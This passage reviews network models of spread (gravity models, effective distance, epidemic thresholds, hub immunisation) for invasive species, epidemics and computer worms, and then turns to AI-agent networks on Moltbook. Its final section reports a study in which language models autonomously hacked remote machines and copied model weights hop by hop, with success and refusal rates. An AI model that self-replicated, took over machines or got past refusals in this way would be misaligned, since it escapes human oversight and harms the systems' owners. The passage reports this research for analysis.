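This resembles a gravity model with an α of 0. Garden centres and people make a county attractive, but an infested county 300 kilometres along the highway counts as much as one 30 kilometres away.

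Strömbom and colleagues started their simulations in 2014 with a single infested county, Berks County in Pennsylvania, and ran them to 2021. They counted a county as infested if it became infested in more than half of the runs. The model was right for 135 of 166 counties, or 81%. It wrongly marked 16 counties as infested and missed 15 that were, so its total number of infested counties was only one too high. The predicted risk in the Pittsburgh area began rising in 2017–18, before officials declared the county infested in 2020.

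This is a respectable result for seven years of simulated spread, but it is not a true forecast. Although the researchers estimated the rate of spread between neighbouring counties from 2014 to 2020 data, they used the counties infested in 2021 to choose the human factors and draw the study region. A fair comparison would count how many counties a simple circle around Berks County gets right. The model also omits climate and host plants, which may explain some of its errors, and some of the counties it wrongly marked as infested may have had lanternflies that nobody had reported.

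*Forecasting global spread of invasive pests and pathogens through international trade* (Montgomery, Walden-Schreiner and colleagues, 2023) uses traded goods instead of trips to model spread worldwide. Its model, PoPS Global, follows the same steps as the boat model. The chance that a pest enters a country depends on the amount of goods that can carry it and on whether it survives the journey. The chance of establishment falls if the importing country has a different climate from the exporter or little land with host plants. A newly invaded country can then export the pest, either immediately or after a delay.

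Montgomery and colleagues calibrated the model on the few known lanternfly introductions. Strömbom and colleagues list only South Korea, Japan and the United States as invaded. The trade model may be useful for ranking countries by risk, but there are too few cases to test whether events it gives a 10% chance happen about one time in ten.

### Weak data, rival models and changing habits

Poor data on trips are a problem for every model of this kind. Survey results depend on who replies, and averages hide differences between people. If a quarter of a county's trips go to the Great Lakes and successive trips are independent, about 19% of successive pairs (0.25 × 0.75) go first to the Great Lakes and then to an inland lake. But if a quarter of the boaters always go to the Great Lakes and the rest never do, no boat makes that journey. For this reason, Leung and colleagues treated their model's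 figure as a maximum, and the observed figures were well below it.

The gravity formula is one of several models of human transport. Chivers and Leung (2012), in *Predicting invasions*, noted that researchers had done little to compare the invasion patterns these models predict. One alternative is a choice model, in which each traveller compares destinations and tends to pick the most appealing. In a common version, the probability of choosing a destination is proportional to exp(V), where V is its appeal. If V is ln W − α ln d, this is exactly the gravity formula. The models differ when V includes other factors, such as the traveller's own habits, or when V falls linearly with distance.

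That last difference matters most for long jumps. Suppose three equally attractive lakes lie 20, 40 and 200 kilometres away. A gravity model with an α of 2 predicts a quarter as many trips to the lake at 40 kilometres as to the one at 20, and a hundredth as many to the lake at 200. A choice model in which appeal falls in proportion to distance can predict the same share for the lake at 40 kilometres, but only about 1 trip to the lake at 200 for every 262,000 to the nearest. A survey of local trips would hardly distinguish the two models, so surveyors need to ask many people about their longest journeys.

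Travellers may also change their habits once they know about an invasion. A modeller can allow for this by lowering the attractiveness of the infested lake, but doing so may increase the predicted movement of boats from that lake to clean ones. In the two-lake example with an α of 2, suppose the nearer lake is infested and successive trips are independent. Before any change in habits, 16% of successive pairs of trips go from the infested lake to the clean one (0.8 × 0.2). If bad publicity halves the infested lake's attractiveness, its share of trips falls to 67%, but the share of pairs that go from the infested lake to the clean one rises to 22%. Its attractiveness would have to fall by about 94% before the share of such pairs dropped below 16%. Washing boats as they leave the infested lake avoids this problem, because it removes mussels without sending more boaters to the clean lake.

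## Effective distance and the order in which places are invaded

Once modellers have figures for the traffic between places, from ticket sales or a gravity model, they can try to work out the order in which an invader will reach them. Distance in kilometres is a poor guide to that order. In *The Hidden Geometry of Complex, Network-Driven Contagion Phenomena*, Brockmann and Helbing (2013) plotted the date of the first confirmed case of the 2009 influenza pandemic in 140 countries against distance from Mexico, where the pandemic began. Distance explained only 4% of the variation in dates. A similar plot for SARS, a lung disease that spread from China in 2003, also showed only a weak relation.

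Patchy reporting could cause some of this disorder, so they also simulated a pandemic that started in Hong Kong and spread between 4,069 airports. The simulation recorded every case, and the disease behaved identically everywhere, but distance in kilometres still explained only 34% of the variation in arrival times.

### A distance based on shares of traffic

Brockmann and Helbing replaced kilometres with an effective distance. If a share P of the passengers leaving one place goes to another, the link between them has the length

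d = 1 − ln P

The length of a route is the sum of the lengths of its links, and the effective distance between two places is the length of the shortest route between them.

Suppose 1 in 1,000 passengers leaving city A flies to city C. The direct link has a length of 1 − ln 0.001, or 7.9. Suppose also that 1 in 10 passengers leaving A flies to city B, and 1 in 10 leaving B flies to C. Each of these links has a length of 3.3, so the route through B, at 6.6, is shorter than the direct link.

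The shares along a route multiply (0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01), so the formula uses a logarithm to turn them into lengths that can be added. The 1 adds a fixed length to every leg.

The effective distance between two places usually depends on the direction of travel. If a small town's airport sends 80% of its passengers to the capital and the capital sends 0.5% of its passengers to the town, the link has a length of 1.2 toward the capital and 6.3 toward the town. A disease that starts in the town should therefore reach the capital much sooner than one that starts in the capital reaches the town.

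In the Hong Kong simulation, effective distance explained 97% of the variation in arrival times. When places are plotted by effective distance, the disease spreads outward as a circular wave at a nearly constant speed, much like the muskrat on Skellam's map, so the arrival time is roughly the effective distance divided by a single effective speed.

### Why the logarithm gives arrival times

Gautreau, Barrat and Barthélemy (2008), in *Global disease spread*, had already worked out how long a disease takes to travel from one city to another. Suppose cases in the first city grow as e^(rt) from a single infected person, and each infected person has a small chance α per day of flying out. If a share P of the travellers goes to the second city, the expected number of infected arrivals by time t is roughly

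(αP/r) · e^(rt)

This number reaches 1 when rt = ln(r/α) − ln P. The exact average is slightly lower:

rt = δ − ln P, with δ = ln(r/α) − 0.577

Iannelli, Koher and colleagues (2016), in *Effective Distances for Epidemics Spreading on Complex Networks*, showed that Brockmann and Helbing's formula is the special case where δ = 1. The effective speed is then approximately the growth rate r.

A tenfold cut in traffic on a link delays arrival by only ln 10/r, where r is the epidemic's growth rate. The simulated epidemic from Hong Kong grew at about 0.14 per day, so the delay would be about 16 days. Travel restrictions can therefore delay arrival, but they have to be very severe to delay it by much.

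### Predicting the order without the dates

In Brockmann and Helbing's approximation, the growth rate affects only the speed of spread, while the effective distances depend only on the traffic. Suppose two cities lie at effective distances of 6 and 9 from the source. At a speed of 0.1 per day, the disease reaches them after 60 and 90 days, and at 0.2 per day, after 30 and 45 days. The disease always takes one and a half times as long to reach the second city, so a health agency can rank the cities by arrival time before anyone has measured the growth rate.

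To predict arrival dates, a forecaster needs the disease's speed and a starting date, and can estimate both from two earlier arrivals. If the disease reaches a city at effective distance 6 on 1 March and another at distance 9 on 31 March, it covers 0.1 units per day and should reach a city at distance 12 around 30 April. First arrivals depend heavily on chance, though, so a forecast based on only two of them could be far off.

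The order also depends partly on the growth rate, because δ contains r. In the Hong Kong simulation, 0.28% of people flew each day, which gives a δ of about 3.4. When that value is added for each leg, the direct route in the example of cities A, B and C has a length of 10.3, compared with 11.3 for the route through B, so the direct route is now shorter. Effective distance with a δ of 1 still fitted the simulation very well, which suggests that such reversals affect few airports or change their arrival times only slightly.

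### Tests on real epidemics

For the real epidemics, Brockmann and Helbing combined the airports into a network of 189 countries with 5,004 links. They report a clear linear relationship between effective distance and arrival time for both influenza and SARS, but do not quantify either fit. The scales of their charts suggest a correlation coefficient of about 0.9 for influenza and about 0.5 for SARS. Effective distance would then explain roughly 80% of the variation in arrival time for influenza but only about a quarter for SARS. SARS reached far fewer countries, 29 in their data, so a few chance journeys could have had a large effect.

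Kuo and Chiu (2021), in *Airline transportation and arrival time of international disease spread*, also tested effective distance on COVID-19. Using airline schedules from 2017, they found that effective distance predicted the disease's arrival in different countries more accurately than geographic distance did.

*Mobility-informed metapopulation models predict the spatio-temporal spread of respiratory epidemics across scales* (Pandey, Zhong and Rennert, 2025) reports a rank correlation of 0.63 between US states' effective distance from Washington state by air and the date of their first reported COVID-19 case. Within South Carolina, the correlation between counties' effective distance and the estimated start of their epidemics was 0.66 when traffic was estimated with a formula, but only 0.40 when it was taken from census data on commuting.

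A county's population did better than either, with a correlation of 0.75 (larger counties had earlier epidemics). The comparison somewhat favors population, because Pandey and colleagues dated each epidemic by working backward from its peak, which tends to give larger counties earlier dates. But tests of effective distance should still include population as a baseline, since large places are usually well connected and may also be quicker to report a case.

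### Finding where an outbreak began

The wave is circular only when the modeller measures distance from the true source, so effective distance can also help locate an unknown origin. Brockmann and Helbing treated each country in turn as the source and calculated how well effective distance from it matched the arrival times. Mexico gave the best match for influenza and China for SARS.

That method needs a nearly complete record of arrivals, which investigators rarely have during an outbreak. Another method can work from a single snapshot. The modeller lists the places that currently have many cases and calculates their effective distances from each candidate source. These distances should have a low average and vary little when measured from the true source.

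The snapshot method correctly identified Mexico as the pandemic's origin in weeks 24, 26 and 27 of 2009, but by week 29 it identified the United States instead. Large secondary outbreaks can hide the origin. Investigators already knew the pandemic had come from Mexico, and Brockmann and Helbing present this result only as a proof of concept.

A 2011 outbreak of *E. coli* in Germany, which caused about 4,000 illnesses and 53 deaths, was a harder case. Contaminated sprouts had spread the bacteria, so the relevant traffic was in food, and the researchers used a gravity model to estimate this traffic between 412 districts. The method picked the correct district, Uelzen, in three of four weekly snapshots. Several other districts scored nearly as well, so in practice the method would have given investigators a shortlist of places to inspect. The test was also retrospective and does not show how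 well the method works with the incomplete reports of an outbreak's first days.

### Counting every route

The shortest route overestimates arrival times, because infected travellers also come by other routes. Gautreau and colleagues combined the routes with the formula

e^(−D) = sum of e^(−L) over all routes

where L is the length of each route and D is the combined distance. In the example with city lengths of 6.6 and 7.9, D is 6.4, so adding the direct flight makes little difference. Ten equally good routes would reduce the distance by ln 10, or 2.3.

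In simulations on the 2,400 largest airports with Hong Kong as the source, ordering cities by the shortest route alone matched the order of their average arrival times for about 93% of pairs. Including more routes improved the results only modestly.

A real epidemic happens only once, however, and a single run is less predictable than the average of a thousand. In single runs starting in Hong Kong, the measure correctly ordered pairs whose lengths differed by more than 2, which made up three quarters of all pairs, more than 80% of the time. For pairs with nearly equal lengths, its accuracy was close to chance. Predictions were slightly worse when the epidemic started at Frankfurt, the airport with the most connections, because the first infected travellers had more possible destinations.

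Iannelli and colleagues found an efficient way to include every possible route, even those that pass through the same airport more than once. For simulated epidemics from São Paulo, this raised the share of variation explained from 96% to 99%. The gain was larger on a randomly rewired version of the US airport network, from 94% to almost 100%, because many similar routes then connected each pair of airports, whereas a few busy routes dominate real airline networks.

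These percentages measure how well a formula approximates a simulation that uses the same traffic data, not how well it predicts a real epidemic. In a real epidemic, errors in the traffic data probably matter more than whether the formula uses one route or all of them.

### Invading species on trade networks

Brockmann and Helbing suggested that effective distance could also describe invasions by species that people carry. Shares of ship voyages or traded goods would then replace shares of air passengers. Direct tests on invading species are scarce. The shipping model by Seebens and colleagues predicted where species were present, so its accuracy does not show how well effective distance predicts the order of arrival.

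Capinha, Essl and colleagues (2022) provide the best evidence on the order of invasion in *The worldwide networks of spread of recorded alien species*. They used the years in which countries first recorded more than 15,000 alien birds, fishes, insects and plants to calculate, for each pair of countries, how often a species was recorded in one and later in the other. A few countries tended to record species early, such as the United States for birds and Italy and France for insects. Many later records came from nearby countries.

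Countries with more trade consistently recorded species earlier, while geographic distance and climate helped predict which countries had the same species. This suggests that trade carries species between continents and that they then spread over shorter distances, so a forecast would need both effective and geographic distance.

Differences in recording could produce part of this pattern, because rich trading countries also employ more biologists. Capinha and colleagues repeated the analysis with the best-known quarter of species, which are easier to identify, and got broadly similar results. This check only partly addresses the problem, because a country that searches harder will also find familiar species sooner.

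Indirect routes matter for border inspections too. Paini and Yemshanov (2012), in *Modelling the Arrival of Invasive Organisms via the International Marine Shipping Network*, studied the khapra beetle, a pest of stored grain that can stay hidden in shipping containers for a long time. They point out that inspectors judged a container's risk only by where it was last loaded. A beetle that entered the container two ports earlier could therefore arrive from a port that looked safe.

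### When traffic gives the wrong order

Traffic can change during an invasion. Kuo and Chiu warn that flight suspensions during the pandemic may have made their 2017 schedules a poor guide to the disease's path. *Multiplex mobility network and metapopulation epidemic simulations of Italy* (2022) found that the average effective distance between possible sources and infected municipalities was twice as large under severe travel restrictions as under milder ones.

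If every route grows or shrinks by the same proportion, the shares and effective distances stay the same, but the arrival times change. Hakai Magazine's *As Global Shipping Grows, Prepare for a Surge of Invasive Species* reports a projection that sea traffic could grow by 240% to 1,209% by 2050. For a species still multiplying at 0.5 per year in its port of departure, that growth would make each new arrival roughly two and a half to five years earlier.

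Routes missing from the data can cause larger errors. Kuo and Chiu describe Tokyo's two main airports as almost infinitely far apart in effective distance, because no regular flights connect them. But an infected passenger could carry a disease between them by train.

If an invasion has several known sources, a modeller can estimate when it would reach a place from each source and use the earliest time. But a modeller who is looking for a single origin may wrongly pick a well-connected place between the real sources.

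Slow establishment is a more basic problem for many species. The formula contains a logarithm because it assumes that the source population keeps growing until the first successful traveller leaves. If the population has already filled its harbour, the expected wait is inversely proportional to the traffic. Suppose a full harbour sends one successful founder to a busy port every 5 years on average, and one to a quiet port every 50 years. The expected wait is then 45 years longer for the quiet port, whereas the formula for a growing population, with an r of 0.5 per year, would give a difference of less than 5 years.

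The order can also depend on the invader. A species with a strong Allee effect, for example, needs many arrivals close together to establish. *Topological data analysis of contagion maps for examining spreading processes on networks* (2014) studied contagions that take hold at a node only if enough of its neighbours already have them. The pattern of spread depended strongly on that threshold, so a map based only on traffic could put places in the wrong order.

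For some species, establishing a population is a bigger obstacle than arriving. According to *Global flows of insect transport and establishment*, the regions that send the most insect species abroad include the Nearctic (most of North America), but the largest flows of species that establish themselves come from other regions, including the western Palearctic (which includes Europe). A modeller can allow for this by multiplying P by the chance that an arrival founds a population. If that chance is 1 in 10 at one port and 1 in 1,000 at another, the link to the second port lengthens by 4.6 more than the link to the first, which could easily reverse the predicted order.

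## Epidemic thresholds and highly connected hubs

Effective distance ranks places by when an invader should reach them, assuming it keeps spreading. But the invader may die out if its reproduction number stays below 1, however short the routes between places are. On a network, the transmission level an infection needs to persist depends heavily on a few highly connected nodes, or hubs.

### A model with reinfection

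In *Epidemic spreading in scale-free networks* (2001), Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani used the susceptible-infected-susceptible (SIS) model, in which every node is either healthy or infected. An infected node transmits along each of its links at a rate ν and recovers at a rate δ. A recovered node can be infected again.

Whether the infection persists depends on the spreading rate, λ = ν/δ. If a node stays infected for 10 days on average and transmits along any one link about once every 100 days, λ is 0.1.

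Suppose every node has about k links. While the infection is rare, an infected node infects roughly λk others before it recovers, so the infection persists if λ is above 1/k, the epidemic threshold. In *Epidemic dynamics and endemic states in complex networks*, Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani simulated a network with an average of 6 links per node and little variation, and found a threshold of 0.164, close to the predicted 0.167.

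### Why hubs lower the threshold

Real networks are usually less even. Let P(k) be the share of nodes that have k links, and ρ_k the infected share of those nodes. Then

dρ_k/dt = −ρ_k + λk(1 − ρ_k)Θ

with time measured in average infection periods. The first term is recovery and the second is new infection. Θ is the probability that a randomly chosen link leads to an infected node. A node with 200 links is at the end of a random link 50 times as often as a node with 4, so Θ weights nodes by their links:

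Θ = Σ k · P(k) · ρ_k / ⟨k⟩

Angle brackets mean an average over all nodes. When the infection is rare, 1 − ρ_k is practically 1. Multiplying the first equation by k·P(k)/⟨k⟩ and adding up over all k gives

dΘ/dt = (λ⟨k²⟩/⟨k⟩ − 1) · Θ

The infection grows if the bracket is positive, so the threshold is

λ_c = ⟨k⟩ / ⟨k²⟩

The square appears because a hub with 50 times as many links as another node catches the infection about 50 times as easily, and then has 50 times as many neighbours to infect.

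In a network of 1,000 nodes, where 990 have 4 links each and 10 hubs have 200 each, the average number of links is 5.96. The average of the squared number of links is 416, of which the hubs contribute 400. The epidemic threshold is the ratio of these averages, 5.96/416, or about 0.014. If every node had 6 links, the threshold would be about 0.17.

### Networks without a typical number of links

In a scale-free network, the share of nodes with k links falls as a power of k, P(k) ~ k^(−γ), usually with γ between 2 and 3. Such a network can arise if new nodes are more likely to link to nodes that already have many links. In the standard model of this process, each new node adds m links and γ is 3. Nodes with 100 to 1,000 links then contribute as much to ⟨k²⟩ as nodes with 10 to 100, because their larger k² makes up for their smaller number. A bigger network has room for bigger hubs, so ⟨k²⟩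 keeps rising with size while ⟨k⟩ stays at 2m, and in an infinite network the threshold is zero.

Every real network is finite, and the limit is a long way off. *Epidemic dynamics on complex networks* credits May and Lloyd with first pointing out that finite size restores a positive threshold. For the standard model, it is approximately

λ_c = 2 / (m · ln N)

where N is the number of nodes. When m is 3, the threshold is 0.072 for ten thousand nodes, 0.048 for a million and 0.032 for a billion. These are low values, but an infection could easily fall below them. The threshold falls faster with size when γ is below 3.

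An infection that persists at a low spreading rate λ also stays rare. Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani calculated that the infected share of nodes in very large networks of this kind is about 2·exp(−1/mλ). When m is 3, this is 7% at a spreading rate of 0.1 and 0.25% at 0.05.

Highly connected hubs may explain a puzzle about computer viruses. In records from 1996 to 2000, virus strains had characteristic lifetimes of roughly 6 to 14 months but infected only a tiny fraction of computers. They lasted this long even though antivirus software was usually available within days or weeks of the first report. In a network where every computer has about the same number of connections, this pattern would require every strain to have a spreading rate barely above the threshold, which is very unlikely. A network with hubs produces the pattern over a wide range of spreading rates. This explanation is plausible,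 but the strains could also have persisted largely because computer owners were slow to update.

### Removing hubs

A node that can't catch or transmit the infection is effectively absent from the network. In the 1,000-node example, the ten hubs hold 2,000 of the 5,960 link ends, so making them immune removes about a third of everyone else's links. The remaining nodes then have 2.7 links on average, and the threshold rises to about 0.33.

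| Network | Threshold |
|---|---|
| All nodes have 6 links | 0.17 |
| 990 nodes have 4 links and 10 have 200 | 0.014 |
| The same, with ten random nodes immune | 0.0145 |
| The same, with the ten hubs immune | 0.33 |

Immunising ten nodes chosen at random hardly changes the threshold, and the ten have only about a one-in-ten chance of including a hub. Random immunisation would have to cover about 96% of the network to match the effect of immunising the ten hubs.

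Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani, in *Immunization of complex networks*, simulated immunising the best-connected nodes first, with a spreading rate of 0.25 and an average of 6 links per node. In a network where nodes had similar numbers of links, immunising about 38% of them eliminated the infection, and choosing the best-connected ones made little difference. In a scale-free network, immunising the best-connected 16% was enough. Random immunisation of the scale-free network reduced the infection only slowly. By the finite-size formula, eliminating the infection this way would require immunising about 81% of nodes in a network of a million.

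Their approximate formula for targeted immunisation, exp(−2/mλ), gives only 7% here, less than half the simulated figure. It assumes that the immune nodes all have far more links than average, but the top 16% includes nodes with as few as eight links. The formula should work better at low spreading rates, when only the largest hubs need protection.

They also ran simulations on a map of part of the Internet with 6,313 nodes. Immunising a random quarter of the nodes cut the number of infections by less than half, whereas immunising the most connected nodes first ended persistent infection when only a very small share of nodes was immunised. The advice for hub-dominated networks is therefore to protect the hubs first, which is almost the reverse of the advice for spongy moths, where destroying small outlying colonies works best.

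### Finding hubs without a map

Targeting hubs requires knowing who has the most links, and that information is rarely available. In *Efficient Immunization Strategies for Computer Networks and Populations*, Cohen, Havlin and ben-Avraham (2003) proposed choosing people at random, asking each to name a random contact, and immunising that contact. A person with 200 acquaintances is on 200 other people's lists of contacts, so this acquaintance method tends to find hubs without anyone having to count links.

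In the example, only 1% of nodes are hubs, but a random contact of a node is a hub at least a third of the time. Immunising one random contact of each of 100 random nodes would reach nearly all ten hubs, along with up to about 65 ordinary nodes. Immunising 100 random nodes would reach one hub on average.

For scale-free networks with γ between 2 and 3, Cohen and colleagues calculated that the method needs to immunise about 25% of nodes, compared with nearly 100% when nodes are chosen at random. In *Improving immunization strategies*, Gallos, Liljeros and colleagues (2007) also put the required coverage at 20 to 25% and rank the method between random and targeted immunisation. The 25% is not directly comparable with the 16% for targeting, because Cohen and colleagues assumed that the infection crosses every link it can and that no node catches it twice.

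The method also requires many queries, about 81% of the number of nodes when γ is 2.5, because many answers repeat the same names. Asking each node for more than one contact reduces the share of nodes that must be asked to about 40%. If a partial map exists, it is worth using, since *Epidemic processes in complex networks* (2014) notes that immunisation works better the more planners know about the network.

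### Corrections to the simple threshold

The formula ⟨k⟩/⟨k²⟩ assumes that links join nodes at random, in proportion to how many links each has. In the example, about 60 of each hub's 200 links would then go to the other nine hubs, which is impossible if two nodes can share only one link. A better estimate of the threshold is 1/Λ, which uses the actual pattern of connections. Λ is the largest eigenvalue of the network's adjacency matrix, a table with a 1 for each pair of linked nodes and a 0 for every other pair. For the example, Λ is roughly 25, so the threshold is about 0.04, nearly three times the value from the simple formula. Immunising the hubs, which are 1% of the nodes, still raises this threshold roughly tenfold, compared with more than twentyfold under the simple formula.

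The eigenvalue can also give a lower threshold than the simple formula. Castellano and Pastor-Satorras (2010), in *Thresholds for epidemic spreading in networks*, explain this with a single hub that has k neighbours. At a low spreading rate, an infected hub infects about λk neighbours before it recovers, and each of them has a chance of about λ of infecting it again. The hub and its neighbours can therefore keep the infection going if λ²k is above 1, or

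λ > 1/√k

For a hub with 200 links, this is 0.071. If the largest hub keeps gaining links as the network grows, the threshold falls towards zero even when γ is above 3 and ⟨k²⟩ stays finite.

This argument depends on reinfection. If nodes become immune after one infection, a hub can't act as a lasting source. Castellano and Pastor-Satorras simulated this kind of infection on networks with a γ of 4.5. The eigenvalue formula predicted thresholds between 0.06 and 0.11, depending on the network's size, but the simulations fitted the simple theory's prediction of 0.31 much better. Castellano and Pastor-Satorras also think the vanishing threshold is of limited interest for real diseases, because people's contacts change quickly and a hub doesn't keep the same neighbours.

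Clustering, the tendency of a node's neighbours to be linked to each other, makes some links redundant for transmission. If Ann infects both Bob and Carol, the link between Bob and Carol can't cause a new infection. Clustering therefore generally makes it harder for an infection to take off than you would expect from the number of links alone, at least when nodes become immune.

In practice, the most important limit may be how many contacts a hub can use. Someone with 5,000 addresses does not write to all of them every day. In *Epidemic spreading and immunization with identical infectivity*, Yang, Ren and colleagues assume that each infected node makes the same number of contacts, A, in each time step. A hub still catches the infection more easily but no longer passes it on more widely. The squared term therefore drops out of the threshold, which becomes 1/A for any network in which links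 are not confined to near neighbours. If nodes in the example could each make only 6 contacts during an infection, the threshold would return to 0.17, its value without hubs.

Hubs remain good targets for immunisation even then. In simulations by Yang and colleagues with two contacts per step and a spreading rate of 0.8, immunising 7% of a scale-free network was enough when they chose the hubs, compared with 35% when they chose nodes at random. The infection reached the hubs early and then spread to less connected nodes.

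Researchers also dispute how common scale-free networks are. Broido and Clauset argued in *Scale-free networks are rare* (2019) that few real networks strictly fit the definition. This weakens claims that a threshold must vanish, because those claims depend on the power law holding for larger and larger hubs. It matters less for a particular network, because researchers can calculate the threshold from its links. In the 1,000-node example, which is not scale-free, ten nodes largely determine the threshold.

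### Hub lakes and ports

Unlike an infected computer, an invaded lake rarely recovers. If zebra mussels almost never disappear from a lake once they establish, δ is close to zero and λ is very large, so the invasion is far above any threshold. Inspecting boats at the busiest lakes could still delay the spread, but the mussels would eventually reach most lakes that boaters visit. The threshold is more useful for a pest that managers can eradicate, such as an insect that inspectors clear from a plant nursery but that returns when the nursery buys infested stock again.

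Some lakes attract far more boats than others, but Leung and colleagues found that traffic rises only as the 0.54 power of what a gravity model predicts. Suppose the model predicts that one lake in a hundred gets 100 times as many boats as each of the others. The actual ratio would be about 12. If each boat counts as a link, the predicted hub would lower the epidemic threshold about 25-fold compared with the same total traffic spread evenly, but the actual hub would only halve it. Boaters who avoid crowded lakes may make the busiest ones much less dominant than the model predicts.

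The evidence on ports is mostly indirect. Capinha and colleagues found earlier records in countries with more trade, which fits the simulations by Yang and colleagues, where infections reached hubs early. But the earlier records may only reflect better recording. Neither study tested whether protecting hubs would have stopped an invasion.

### The network of AI agents on Moltbook

Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents that opened in late January 2026, let researchers measure a large network of agents. The agents post messages and comment on each other's posts, as people do on Reddit. Researchers treat each agent as a node and each comment as a link from the commenter to the author.

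Holtz (2026), in *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph*, analysed Moltbook's first three and a half days, when 6,159 agents posted or commented. Agents replied to 11.7 others on average, but the median was 1, so a few very active repliers accounted for much of the network. The average shortest path between two agents, ignoring the direction of replies, was only 2.91 links. Ting, Minetaki and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Agent Interactions in MoltBook through Social Network Analysis*, found a similar average of 3.44 in a much smaller sample of 3,050 posts.

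Attention was also concentrated on a minority of agents. *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook* (Hou and Ji, 2026) found that the top 10% of agents received nearly half of all incoming interactions. In a larger data set of 39,924 users, *Emergence of Fragility in LLM-based Social Networks* (Sodano, Sciangula and colleagues, 2026) found that the median agent received comments from 6 others and the most popular from 1,031. The distribution had a heavy tail, but a power law did not fit its whole range, so the paper concluded that the network was not strictly scale-free.

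Sodano and colleagues also removed agents from the network and measured how much of its largest connected part survived.

| Agents removed | Random choice | Those who received comments from the most agents | Those who commented on the most agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 98% | 75% |
| 5% | 94% | 73% | 59% |
| 10% | 86% | 64% | 45% |
| 20% | 78% | 49% | 15% |

Removing agents at random does almost no damage beyond the loss of those agents. Removing the most active commenters breaks up the network much faster, probably because many of the remaining agents have few other links.

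This is good evidence of fragility, but it doesn't give an epidemic threshold. The test ignored the direction of links, and direction matters for anything that spreads through text. An agent that comments on a thousand posts may have read all of them, but it can't pass anything on unless other agents read its comments. In a directed network, the average product of incoming and outgoing links replaces ⟨k²⟩, so an agent lowers the threshold most if it reads widely and has many readers. Holtz found that only about 20% of reply links ran in both directions. In Sodano and colleagues' data, only a third of users belonged to the largest group whose members could all reach one another along directed links. If comments were the only channel, an infection that depends on reinfection could not easily persist outside such groups.

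Comments also miss some contact, because agents can read posts without replying. The network of who reads whom could be denser than any of these studies show.

How much of this activity the agents produced by themselves is also unclear. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) investigated this using the timing of posts, because the software behind many agents wakes them on a regular schedule, typically every four hours or more. Regular posting therefore suggests that an agent is running on its own, and irregular posting that a person prompted it. Of 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3% looked autonomous, 54.8% looked human-influenced and the rest were unclear. Timing can mislead, since a technical fault can make an autonomous agent post irregularly and a person can schedule regular posts. But irregular posters returned first after a 44-hour shutdown that required operators to reconnect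 their agents, which supports the method.

Some of the hubs may have been accounts that people ran with scripts. Li found that four accounts had written 32% of all comments, with timing coordinated to within a second. After the platform intervened, their share of activity fell to 0.5%. Li also cites security researchers who found that about 17,000 human accounts controlled the site's claimed 1.5 million agents. If one person runs several hubs, blocking that person could remove them all, but they could quickly replace the hubs with new accounts.

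## Measured spread of computer worms, AI agents and infectious instructions

The Moltbook studies mapped which agents replied to which, but those links don't show how fast anything would spread along them. The best records of spreading speed on computer networks come from worms that circulated more than twenty years ago.

### Code Red, Slammer and phone viruses

The Code Red worm infected about 359,000 computers in less than 14 hours on 19 July 2001. Slammer infected at least 75,000 on 25 January 2003, most of them within ten minutes. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) gives a doubling time of about 37 minutes for Code Red and 8.5 seconds for Slammer.

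Both worms tried internet addresses at random, so distance made no difference. If an infected machine tries s addresses per second, and N of the roughly 4.3 billion possible addresses belong to vulnerable machines, the early growth rate is

r = s · N / 4.3 billion

As the worm spreads, more of its infection attempts land on machines that already have it, so growth slows along a logistic curve. The Fisher–KPP equation without its movement term gives the same curve. The worm's spread has no front because new infections appear everywhere at once.

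By this formula, each Code Red machine was in effect trying about 4 addresses a second, and each Slammer machine about 4,700. Code Red had to wait for an answer from each address before continuing. Slammer fitted into a single packet of 404 bytes and needed no answer, so it could send packets as fast as the machine's connection allowed. After about three minutes, infected machines were sending more than 55 million packets a second. Growth then fell below the logistic curve because parts of the network could carry no more traffic. At its early rate, Slammer would have spread from one machine to 90% of vulnerable machines in under three minutes.

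Some phone viruses do depend on distance. Wang, González and colleagues (2009), in *Understanding the Spreading Patterns of Mobile Phone Viruses*, simulated outbreaks using the call and location records of 6.2 million customers. A Bluetooth virus can only reach phones a few metres away, so it spread slowly as people went about their daily movements. Given enough time, it could still reach every susceptible phone, because people keep meeting others.

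A virus that spreads by multimedia message can reach anyone in the phone's address book, and in the simulations it finished spreading within hours. But it can only infect phones that run the operating system it was written for. Suppose each phone can pass the virus to ten others. If 5% of phones run the right system, an infected phone infects 0.5 others on average and the outbreak dies out, but if 20% do, it infects two and the outbreak grows. In the real call records, the share needed for a large outbreak was about 10%, and no smartphone system had reached it at the time. Wang, González and colleagues thought this explained why no major phone virus had yet broken out, and warned that the protection would disappear as one system became dominant.

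### Copying a model from machine to machine

An AI agent that copies itself has to move far more data than a worm, and then start the copy on a machine powerful enough to run it. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues at Palisade Research, 2026) tested whether current models can do this. The team gave one instruction to Qwen3.6-27B, an openly available model, on a machine in Canada. With no human intervention after that, the model copied itself to machines in the United States, Finland and India, one after another, in 2 hours and 41 minutes, or about 54 minutes per hop.

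The experiment measured a generation interval but not a growth rate. Each machine had exactly one next target, so R could not be higher than 1. Estimating R also requires knowing how often attempts succeed and how many targets a copy can find.

Air and colleagues measured success rates with another model, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B. After each successful hop, they saved the new machine's state and started many further attempts from it.

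| Hop | Attempts | Refusals | Working copies | Success, excluding refusals | Success, all attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 124 | 77 | 9 | 19% | 7% |
| 2 | 114 | 0 | 10 | 9% | 9% |
| 3 | 421 | 327 | 6 | 6% | 1% |

The fall from 19% to 6% does not establish that copies get worse with each generation, because each hop had different targets and the gap between 9% and 6% could easily be chance. Refusals also varied too much between hops to ignore, and they would occur in a real outbreak unless whoever started it had found wording that the model accepts.

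With one attempt per hop and no refusals, the chance of completing all three hops would be about 1 in 1,000. But a copy can try again, and at a success rate of 9% it needs about 11 attempts on average to produce one working copy, or about 16 at 6%. R is therefore above 1 if the copy can make more attempts than that before someone shuts it down and doesn't run out of suitable machines.

Success rates are also rising quickly. Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, produced a working copy in 6% of runs, and Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, did so in 81%. Both copied Qwen's weights because they had no access to their own. Opus 4 gained full control of the target in all 36 runs but got a working copy running in only two, so its failures all came after the break-in.

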